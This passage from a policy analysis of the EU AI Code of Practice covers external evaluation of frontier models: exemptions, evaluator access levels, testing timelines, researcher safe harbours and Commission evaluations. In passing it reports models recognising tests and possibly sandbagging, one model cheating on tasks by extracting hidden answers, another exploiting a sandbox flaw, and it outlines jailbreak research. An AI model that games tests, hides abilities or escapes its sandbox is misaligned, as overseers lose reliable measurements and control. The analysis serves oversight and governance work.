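A signatory can proceed without an outside evaluator if it searches early and promptly notifies the evaluators it identifies, but still fails to appoint a qualified one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search, not as a fixed minimum. A company that directly approached every known specialist in a narrow field might also satisfy the condition. A 20-day call that closed the day before launch would not count as early.

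It is less clear whether the exemption applies if qualified evaluators exist but reject the company's fee or contract. If every failure to appoint an evaluator counted, a company could exempt itself by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. In the Code's recitals, signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which weighs against this reading.

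A company that searches for an outside evaluator but finds none must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose it has decided that cyber risk becomes unacceptable once a model can solve 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and a new model solves 44% in internal tests. The company might consider a safety margin of 5 percentage points sufficient if an outside evaluator confirmed that result, but might need 10 points otherwise. The model would pass with the 5-point margin. With the 10-point margin it would fail, and the company would have to add safeguards and assess the risk again before release.

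The Code does not specify how large the extra margin must be. A company could argue that its internal tests were so thorough that the missing evaluation adds very little uncertainty. It would have to defend that view in its report to the AI Office, and the report must include details of the safety margins it used.

Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger small mid-caps, have the same duty to use outside evaluators. They can ask the AI Office for help, and the Office may provide support or resources, but the Code does not require it to. A small developer that cannot afford an evaluator could therefore depend on the Office's help to meet the commitment. These companies may also give less detail in their Model Reports where their size and capacity require it.

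### Who checks the company's decision?

The company initially decides whether it needs an outside evaluator and chooses which one to use, which is a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out a favourable auditor. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues more broadly that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance and that providers are not compelled to disclose choices such as when to stop testing.

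For outside evaluation, the Code partly meets the objection by requiring signatories to give reasons. Under Measure 7.4, a company that used no outside evaluator must justify in its Model Report how it met the conditions for one of the two exemptions. A company that did use one must explain its choice of evaluator using the qualification criteria. Under Measure 7.3, a company that relied on a comparison with a reference model must show how both models met the criteria in Appendix 2. The report must also state whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to release the model.

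The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public often learns much less. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, neither Google DeepMind nor xAI named its outside testers. Under the Code, each would have to explain its choice to the AI Office.

Measure 7.4 may leave a gap when a company uses an outside evaluator for some risks but not others. The company must justify the lack of an evaluator if "no independent external evaluator was involved". In the worked example, an outsider would test the model for cyber risk, so the company could argue that Measure 7.4 doesn't require it to justify having no evaluator for biology. It would still have to justify the biology exemption under Measure 7.3, because it relied on a reference model. But if it had instead searched for a biology evaluator and found none, it would clearly have to explain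 this only if Measure 7.4 is read as applying to each risk separately. That reading fits Appendix 3.5 better, since the duty to use an evaluator also applies risk by risk.

The AI Office does not have to approve an exemption before release. It normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, but it need not justify the lack of an outside evaluator. The AI Office could therefore receive that justification as late as three weeks after the model goes on the market.

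The Office can then ask questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. A written justification gives the Office specific points to check, such as which benchmarks the company chose, when it opened its call for evaluators and why it rejected those who replied.

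The AI Office's task would be easier if the Code defined terms such as "negligible", "material" and "early" more precisely. Without common thresholds, two companies with the same test results could reach different conclusions about whether they need an outside evaluator. The European Commission says signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could agree on common thresholds.

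## What access, information and time must evaluators get?

A company that has signed the Code must give its outside evaluators adequate access to the model, and enough information, time and other resources to test it properly. Appendix 3.4, which binds only signatories, lists what this can include. Much of the list applies only "as appropriate", and the only number it gives for these resources is a benchmark of 20 business days. In the 2026 tests for which a duration is public, evaluators had about a week or less.

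### Access to the model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers and transforms them in many stages to compute a score for every possible next token. Ordinary users see only the resulting text. Samwald and colleagues list several kinds of deeper access in the appendix.

Logits are the model's final scores before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question about a hazardous procedure. A tester who sees only the answers has to estimate this chance from repeated tries, and after 100 tries the standard error is still about 4.6 percentage points. A tester with the logits can calculate the 70% from a single run. This helps less when the model reasons at length before answering, because the probability then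 varies with the reasoning.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it runs. Testers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them, such as one that appears when the model treats a situation as a test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability (sandbagging). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports significant awareness of being tested. The model did not always put this awareness into words, so testers who read only its text would have missed some of it.

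Gradients show how a small change to each input or weight would change the output. Testers can use them to search systematically for inputs that get past the model's refusals, or to train the model further on a dangerous task. Testers who lack access to gradients may miss weaknesses that someone with stolen weights could find.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before their final answer. It can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, misread the instructions or refused. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) had access to the raw chain of thought when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw the model reason about the test environment.

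The appendix also mentions the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Testers without it may mistake a refusal for an inability. Even a helpful-only version needs checking. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's helpful-only version showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small share of sensitive biology tasks, though the company thought this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

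### Information, computing power and engineering support

Signatories must also give evaluators information about the model, as appropriate for the risk and the method. The information includes the system prompt, which is the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. For example, Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the system prompt of its own app. An evaluator who tested the model without that prompt could get a different result from one who tested the app, and might not know why.

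With information about the training data, outside testers can better judge what the model may have learned, for example whether the company filtered out papers on dangerous viruses. They may also find that test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than ability. With the company's own test sets and past results, they can repeat its tests and look for gaps and contradictions.

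Evaluators need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineering support to find faults that make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic's staff found such a fault in a test where a model must make a small language model train faster. The test had run on several types of processor, which distorted the results. After the staff switched to a single type and ran about 30 trials per model, Claude Opus 4.7's measured speed-up rose from 34.8-fold to 50.7-fold. The fault had affected every earlier run, and an outside team with time for only one attempt per task would probably have missed it too.

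Evaluation teams must have enough staff as well, but for outside evaluators the company can accept their own assurance that they do.

### The 20-day benchmark

Under the appendix, evaluators must have time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", so a shorter period is not automatically a breach. A company might justify ten days for an established automated test, while a new kind of test might need more than 20.

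The text also does not explicitly require that evaluators have the model for the whole period. If a team prepared its tests on an older model for 15 days and then had the new one for five days, the company could claim to have met the benchmark. That claim would be weak if the tests broke on the new model and the team had no time to fix them.

### Keeping the tests secret from the provider

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission. A company that kept the test questions could train its next model on them, which would raise the model's score without making it safer. Some questions are also hazardous, or valuable to the evaluator who wrote them.

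In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind and xAI said they did not log or retain this material, and Anthropic used settings that prevented storage. OpenAI offered such settings on request, where technically feasible. The Code requires the company to ask permission before it stores anything.

The ban may conflict with a company's safeguards. To block cyberattacks, for example, Anthropic screens all traffic to Fable 5 with a probe and passes suspicious requests to a second model. Read literally, the ban could prohibit this automated analysis during a test. More plausibly, it prohibits only analysis that undermines the test. Evaluators who want to examine the safeguards need them switched on anyway. A company that wants to keep logs in case an evaluator misuses the model should still get permission in advance.

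### What counts as adequate?

The Code does not define "adequate", but it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. A company can use this wording to narrow the list. It could argue, perhaps correctly, that evaluators don't need gradients to find out whether a model gives accurate instructions for growing a virus.

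But the access must be adequate for evaluations that meet the rest of Appendix 3. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to draw out a model's abilities, and must match the skills of the people who might misuse it. A company's own risk scenario might include a criminal group that steals the weights and retrains the model. An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the model cannot match that group, so it is hard to call the evaluator's access adequate for that scenario.

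The Code's security rules can conflict with evaluators' need for access. Signatories must give access to unreleased weights only to the people and software that need it, and protect the interfaces to those weights. The security rules suggest limiting the rate of output, which makes the weights harder to extract but also slows an evaluator who needs thousands of test runs. The rules on evaluation, however, suggest adapting rate limits so that testers can see a model's full ability. The company has to reconcile the two, perhaps by setting a higher limit for named evaluators.

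The duty to give outsiders access is also subject to Appendix 4.4, which requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control them. A tester who works directly with the weights would need a check, but one who only sends prompts through an API probably would not. It is less clear whether a tester who fine-tunes the model through an API needs one, because they change a copy of the weights without seeing them. If the company starts the checks late, they could take up much of the test period.

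### A proposal for three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-binding scale to make the Code's terms more concrete. Companies, evaluators and regulators could share the scale, which combines access to the model, information about it and time.

Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. They may also see the chain of thought, use a helpful-only version of the model, or test it with the safety filters switched off. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, control over how it selects each token, and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data. White-box access adds full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluators choose, and direct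 access to the safety filters.

The proposal divides information into four types: training data, the set-up in which the model will run, internal evaluations and safeguards. A company can disclose each type at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure means simple assurances about the results, substantial disclosure means a description of methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure means full reports and transcripts.

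Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses with existing tools. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, because evaluators with access to logits need fewer runs to get precise results. But evaluators with little time may be unable to read much of the information they receive. Information also cannot fully replace access to the model's interior, which makes it much easier to find a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

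They combine these elements into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including chain of thought, helpful-only version and filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, assurances about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
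| 2 | Level 1, plus fine-tuning, token probabilities, control of sampling and filter responses | Level 1, plus tool settings and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
| 3 | Level 2, plus activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning and full access to filters | Level 2, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | A very large jump, where the release decision depends on the results |

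Charnock and colleagues match level 1 access to "best practice" in the Code, level 2 to "the state of the art" and level 3 to "more innovative" methods. They treat level 1 as the minimum, partly because the Code separately provides for some outsiders to receive model versions with the fewest safeguards after release. They class level 2 as the state of the art because companies have offered parts of it before. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, along with details of their design and known weaknesses. They also consider level 2 clearly feasible, because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to handle any that remain. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model.

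This reading may set the minimum too low. The Code defines best practice as what providers accept as best, so if they all gave little access, level 1 would require little. According to the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Level 2 is therefore the more natural starting point for a model that might be dangerous, and level 1 for easier cases. Charnock and colleagues accept that neither best practice nor the state of the art is always enough, and that others may read the Code differently.

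### What evaluators have received in practice

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, no company reported giving outside testers more than black-box access. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai provided a helpful-only or base model through an API, and Google DeepMind switched off its safety filters. The longest pre-release access for any outside evaluator was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. Only xAI's figure is certainly above 20 business days (four weeks). Other evaluators may have had much less time.

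*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles testing durations for 2026 from company documents. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The table combines these figures with details from Anthropic and METR.

| Model, release month in 2026 | Evaluator | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
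| Claude Opus 4.6, February | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | 3 working days | Pre-release version |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | US CAISI, a government testing centre | One week | Pre-release version |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Apollo Research | Not stated; first version arrived 12 days before launch | Two successive versions |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |
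| Claude Mythos 5, June | METR | Not stated | API and a small amount of company information |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR | Not stated | API, final and "railfree" versions, raw chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire |

None of the stated durations reaches 20 business days, so none meets even level 1 of Charnock and colleagues' scale. UK AISI had three working days, which is 15% of that 20-day benchmark and fewer than the eight days it had for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, according to miclchen. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, another blogger, thezvi, quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who welcomed Anthropic's openness about this but complained that outside testers had no time for meaningful tests.

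These figures do not prove that either company broke its commitments, because other evaluators may have had longer, some risks may have qualified for the exemption for similarly safe models, and the 20 days are only an example. But a company that allowed three days for a new and demanding test would have trouble explaining why that was enough.

METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly, but could not find one. It concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would have needed more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

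METR had broader access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its main result was still unreliable. It tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working hours, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it left those attempts out. The last figure had a range from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. White-box access alone would not have solved this problem, but time to write tasks that were harder to cheat on might have helped.

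Companies also have other outsiders test their models. For Mythos 5, biological defence specialists at Deloitte used an earlier snapshot, and UK AISI tested the model's cyber abilities, safeguards and behaviour. UK AISI also ran a simulated cyberattack test on Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes tests by METR and other outsiders. Under the Code, the signatory chooses its evaluators, and no evaluator, including a government institute, has a right to test a particular model.

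To answer some questions, evaluators need access to the company as well as the model. METR warns that future models might appear better behaved only because they have learned to evade the developer's monitoring. It says evaluators cannot check this in a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to internal systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Appendix 3.4 does not expressly cover monitoring systems or staff interviews, which is one reason for the newer practice of placing evaluators inside companies.

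### Security against thoroughness

Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues point to research that used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and warn that activations and gradients could help an attacker reconstruct more of the model. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Outsiders who learned how the safety filters work would know how to get round them, and evaluators who work for several developers could carry know-how from one to another. A small evaluator that held a copy of the weights might also be easier to hack than the developer.

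The model itself can cause a security problem during a test. One of Anthropic's external partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Outside tests also require company staff to prepare secure accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, and a long test can delay a release. If the company keeps training the model during those four weeks, the evaluators may test a version that differs too much from the one it releases.

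The main argument for deeper access is that shallow tests miss dangerous abilities. Testers with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which prompts they choose. More access can also prevent false positives, because evaluators can repeat a surprising result before they report it. A favourable result is also less useful to the company if regulators and customers know that the evaluator had three days and could not look inside the model.

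Fear of theft justifies caution about giving evaluators gradients, activations and above all copies of the weights. It hardly justifies keeping tests short, since an evaluator who already has API access learns few extra secrets from two more weeks of it. Charnock and colleagues think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably deal with the remaining risks. They base this largely on experience in other industries, though, and such safeguards are less proven for white-box tests of the most advanced models.

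### Testing without handing over the model

Evaluators rarely need their own copy of the weights. A company can keep the weights on its servers and build an API that returns token probabilities or selected activations, or that fine-tunes the model on the evaluators' data. Evaluators can then run only the analyses the API supports. The company can give them accounts that expire automatically, limit each account to the functions they need, and record who used what. The ban on storing test inputs and outputs without permission also applies to these records.

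In on-premise testing, evaluators work at the company's site and on its machines. The company can screen and escort them, and have them read documents in a room where they cannot take copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information only to part of the evaluation team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. On-premise testing can allow very deep access, but using the company's equipment may make it harder for evaluators to hide their tests from the company.

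A secure enclave can let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company the test questions. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The hardware can also certify which program is running. The company loads the weights, the evaluator loads the questions, and the agreed program releases only the results, such as a score. The Code already asks signatories to use this kind of hardware, as appropriate, to protect unreleased weights while they are in use. But the parties may all have to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues say these tools must become more efficient for very large computations. A fixed program also makes it harder for evaluators to follow up an unexpected result.

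A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The company could publish a digital fingerprint of its model and later prove that the model with that fingerprint achieved a certain score. This would stop it from secretly substituting a different model, but would not show that the test was good. The proof also requires a lot of computing power for large models.

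When information is too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the evaluators, who would have to trust that the system left out nothing important. They also propose a separate four-level scale for how much confidence an audit can give. They place the best current practice at the first level and judge that the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level.

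## What access do researchers get after release?

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, signatories must normally give outside researchers free access to a model with systemic risk once it is on the market. The measure does not bind other companies, and the Act itself gives researchers no right to such access. This commitment is part of post-market monitoring, in which a company watches a released model for signs that a risk it accepted has become unacceptable.

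### What a signatory must open

Under the text that Samwald and colleagues drafted, "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators must get "adequate free access" to:

- the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk in question;
- that version's chains of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, and its chains of thought where available.

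Any customer can pay to use the marketed version, so free access mainly saves researchers money. It is less useful if ordinary rate limits still apply, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, these can stop testers from running enough tests for reliable statistics. Access to the other two items is more useful because companies often withhold them from customers.

The company can provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. Measure 3.5 does not mention activations, gradients, engineering support or details of the training data, all of which the Code lists among the resources for evaluation teams before release. The measure also sets no minimum period of access. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers who want to repeat one another's experiments need the same version of a model to stay available after newer ones replace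 it. The Code does not require a company to keep the older version running.

The Code does not define an adequate number of evaluators either. The number, the selection criteria and the security measures may differ for each item on the list. A company might therefore let 200 researchers use the marketed version through an API, but let only five use the helpful-only version, and only at its offices.

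A model that is similarly safe or safer for a given risk is exempt here too, so the same comparison can exempt it from outside evaluation both before and after release. But a company that looked for a pre-release evaluator and found none is not exempt from Measure 3.5, so it must still give researchers access to the model after release.

### Choosing among applicants

Signatories must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications", which implies that researchers can apply without an invitation. The Code lets each signatory choose the criteria and does not require it to explain a rejection or offer an appeal.

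The company may look at the results of this research, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk from the model. It needs the researchers' express permission to train its models on their inputs or the model's outputs. Before release, it needs permission even to store or analyse this material if doing so would undermine the evaluation. A researcher studying a released model may therefore find that the company has fixed a weakness before the study is finished, which is good for users but can make the result harder to reproduce.

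### Protection from retaliation

A signatory also promises not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Legal retaliation could be a lawsuit for breach of the terms of use, and technical retaliation could be the suspension of an account. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly permits it;
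2. do not deliberately read, alter or exploit users' sensitive or confidential data in breach of EU law, and, if they come across such data, keep only what they need, share none of it and erase it as soon as the law allows;
3. do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public;
4. do not turn their findings into threats against the company, its users or others in the supply chain;
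5. follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Disclosure under a policy and timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat. A researcher can therefore tell the company when a paper will be published without losing protection, but cannot demand money to withhold the paper.

Companies could have used the fifth condition to suppress research by writing a strict procedure. To prevent this, the Code requires the procedure to bar the company from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code does not specify who decides whether a longer delay is necessary or how long it can last.

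### A researcher who wants to publish

Suppose a university researcher with access to a model under Measure 3.5 finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. The jailbreak makes the model give detailed answers to dangerous questions about biology. The researcher runs enough tests to show that it works reliably, keeps the answers secure, and reports it to the company on Monday 1 February 2027.

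Ignoring public holidays, the 30 business days end on Monday 15 March. If the company fixes the problem in February, it has little reason to object to a paper published after 15 March. If it has done nothing by then, the researcher can still publish, because the time limit does not depend on a fix.

The company might reply that the jailbreak still works and that a paper would help people who want to build biological weapons. This is close to the Code's example of an exceptional case. If a fix is due on 29 March, the company could easily justify delaying publication by two more weeks, but it would struggle much more to justify an indefinite ban, especially if the researcher offered to describe the weakness in general terms and leave out the exact prompts.

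The researcher could lose access well before March, because many dangerous requests in a row look like an attack and the company's automated systems might suspend the account. The company could say that it was enforcing its ordinary rules, not retaliating. The better reading is that a signatory cannot give someone access for safety research and then cut it off for doing that research. A researcher would still be wise to get a written exemption for the account before the tests begin.

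### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

The public programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories, give researchers less access than Measure 3.5 provides for. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a scheme for work on AI safety and alignment. As of about May 2026, successful applicants normally received $1,000 in API credits. That pays for 2,000 short-prompt tests at 50 cents each, but only 20 long tasks in which the model uses tools, at $50 each.

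The credits are for standard models only. Anthropic says it reserves non-public versions for "a very limited number" of partners who test before release. It names the research areas it favours, but it can reject an application for any reason and does not explain its decisions. Participants must follow its usage policy, even for research on jailbreaks. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can seek an exemption through that person, which puts outsiders at a disadvantage. The programme predates the Code, and Anthropic may give some evaluators deeper access by private agreement. But this scheme alone would not satisfy Measure 3.5, because it excludes the version with the fewest safeguards.

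Anthropic refers other jailbreak researchers to its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current safety filters. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, without its express consent. Anthropic may also use everything they submit to develop its models, among other purposes.

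In the example above, the researcher could publish on 15 March under the Code but might never be allowed to under the bounty's terms. A company can offer a bounty alongside the Code's access for evaluators if the bounty is an optional extra for people who would rather have the money. It cannot offer a bounty in place of that access, because Measure 3.5 lists bug bounties as one method of monitoring and deals with evaluators' access separately.

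Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* includes a promise not to sue researchers. The February 2025 version, which predates the Code by five months, covers ordinary security flaws in Anthropic's websites and computer systems but excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and the researcher must wait for written notice before publishing, with no deadline for that notice. This version would not meet the Code's fifth condition.

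OpenAI's formal terms are more restrictive toward this research than its public statements. The services agreement it used in 2025 forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The clause has no exception for research and, read literally, would make an ordinary jailbreak study a breach of contract.

OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bug bounty in March 2026 for problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's AI agent. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, although researchers can apply to occasional private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risk. OpenAI also excluded jailbreaks from a vulnerability policy in November 2025, but encouraged people to report them elsewhere.

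OpenAI used to be more explicit about protection. Under its bug bounty rules in July 2024, it offered no reward for jailbreaks but promised legal protection for research on them that followed the rules. Researchers had to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI allowed publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The Code sets a limit rather than a target, and the limit is less than half as long, at 30 business days (about six weeks).

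OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how it follows the safety chapter, says the company "may" seek advice from outside experts, including independent evaluators. It does not give criteria for researchers who want access after release or explain how to apply. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* page offers a form for customers' questions and copyright complaints but does not mention applications from researchers.

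### Where the idea came from

Computer security has an established practice called a safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue anyone who looks for flaws in its software in good faith and reports them responsibly. Adan and colleagues trace the call for similar protection for AI evaluators to a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, and to researchers' fear of losing access or facing legal threats.

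Longpre and colleagues proposed that the major developers commit to protecting public-interest safety research from lawsuits (a legal safe harbour) and account suspensions (a technical safe harbour). They argued that companies' own access programmes were no substitute, because a company that picks the researchers can favour those it finds agreeable.

The Code's ban on "legal or technical retaliation" matches the two parts of this proposal. The Code also goes further by requiring free access to a version with few safeguards, which a promise not to punish researchers would not provide. But it lets the company choose the researchers, and it covers only systemic risks, so a study of whether a model gives worse advice to women than to men might well fall outside it.

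It is also unclear whether the Code protects researchers whom the company has not selected. Measure 3.5 forbids retaliation against "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those who received access under it. On that reading, someone who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary paid account would have no protection. One could argue for a broader reading, because the Code says its measures are meant to reduce systemic risk, and an uninvited researcher can help do that just as well. A company could end the uncertainty by promising not to retaliate against anyone who meets the five conditions.

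### Could a researcher enforce the promise?

A researcher probably could not enforce Measure 3.5 directly, because the Code is a voluntary commitment, not a contract with researchers. A wrongly rejected applicant would have trouble finding a legal basis for demanding access.

Researchers are better protected if the company repeats the promise in an access agreement, because they can then rely on the contract, including any clause on publication. Without an agreement, a researcher sued by the company for bypassing its safeguards could still point to the company's signature and argue that it should not go back on a public commitment. Whether a court would accept that argument would depend on the law governing the dispute.

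The more realistic remedy is to tell the AI Office, which checks whether signatories follow the Code. Article 89 of the Act gives companies that build on a model, but not researchers, a formal right to complain about its provider. The Office can still act on what researchers tell it, though it has no duty to restore someone's account.

Retaliation can also be hard to prove. A company that dislikes a paper can let the author's access expire and give the next place to someone else. Adan and colleagues say that credits from a provider give evaluators only partial control over their resources, since the provider can withdraw them. Measure 3.5 forbids retaliation but does not guarantee renewal, so it only partly solves this problem.

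### Models with downloadable weights

Researchers depend much less on the company when they can download a model's weights. They can run the model on their own computers, read its activations, use gradients to search for weaknesses, and retrain it to remove its refusals. The company cannot suspend their account or see their test questions, and the version they study does not change. They may still have to follow the model's licence. Even companies that have not signed the Code, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, make this research possible when they publish weights.

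A signatory can also meet Measure 3.5 by publishing the weights, but only "as appropriate". If a company published a small model and sold a more capable version through an API, researchers would still need access to the version it sold. Researchers may also be unable to afford the hardware to run a published model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. A university without such equipment could download the model for free but not run it, so publishing the weights would arguably not give it adequate free access.

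Retraining is also an imperfect substitute for the company's own helpful-only version. It can damage the model's abilities, so a poor result might mean either that the model is harmless or that the researchers retrained it badly. Researchers cannot learn from the weights what the company trained the model on, what it found in its own tests, or how the filters around its hosted product work.

Downloadable weights also complicate the 30-day rule. A company can repair a model on its own servers before a paper appears, but not the copies people have already downloaded. The company could argue that this makes publication unusually dangerous and justifies a longer delay. The researcher could answer that waiting will not make those copies safer, and that their users need to know about the weakness.

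Outside researchers who have a model's weights cannot see how other people use the model. Companies that host their own models have some of this information. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research institutions run their own studies of Claude usage data through a tool designed to protect users' privacy. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, even its developer may have no usage data to share.

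## When and how can the Commission evaluate a model itself?

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and to demand the access needed, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Commission had apparently not used it by early December.

### Two grounds for an evaluation

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page lets the AI Office evaluate a model either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks.

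The Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can do this for any general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk, but the Commission has to ask for information first. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that a provider has to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Suppose a provider reports that its model failed 95% of a set of hacking tasks. Transcripts of the tests might satisfy the Office that the model attempted the tasks. If the provider withholds the transcripts, or if they show that the model repeatedly refused, the Office has a reason to run the test itself.

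The Act does not define "insufficient", so a provider might argue that a complete set of documents is always enough. Under that reading, the Office could not test a model to check documents it had reason to doubt, which is when a test is most useful.

The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at Union level. It can do this only for models with systemic risk, and it does not have to request information first. The Act mentions one trigger in particular, a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, and it must give its reasons. The Office can also act without an alert, for example after a serious incident, and an alert does not oblige it to evaluate the model.

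### The steps before access

The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It does not need the Board's consent.

The AI Office may then open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. The provider might persuade the Office that a test is unnecessary, or the Office might learn which version of the model to ask for. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to make this dialogue compulsory. The Commission left the dialogue optional, which lets it move faster after an incident but gives the provider less chance to influence the request.

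To obtain access, the Commission adopts a decision that states its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Under Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It can set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it can handle at once).

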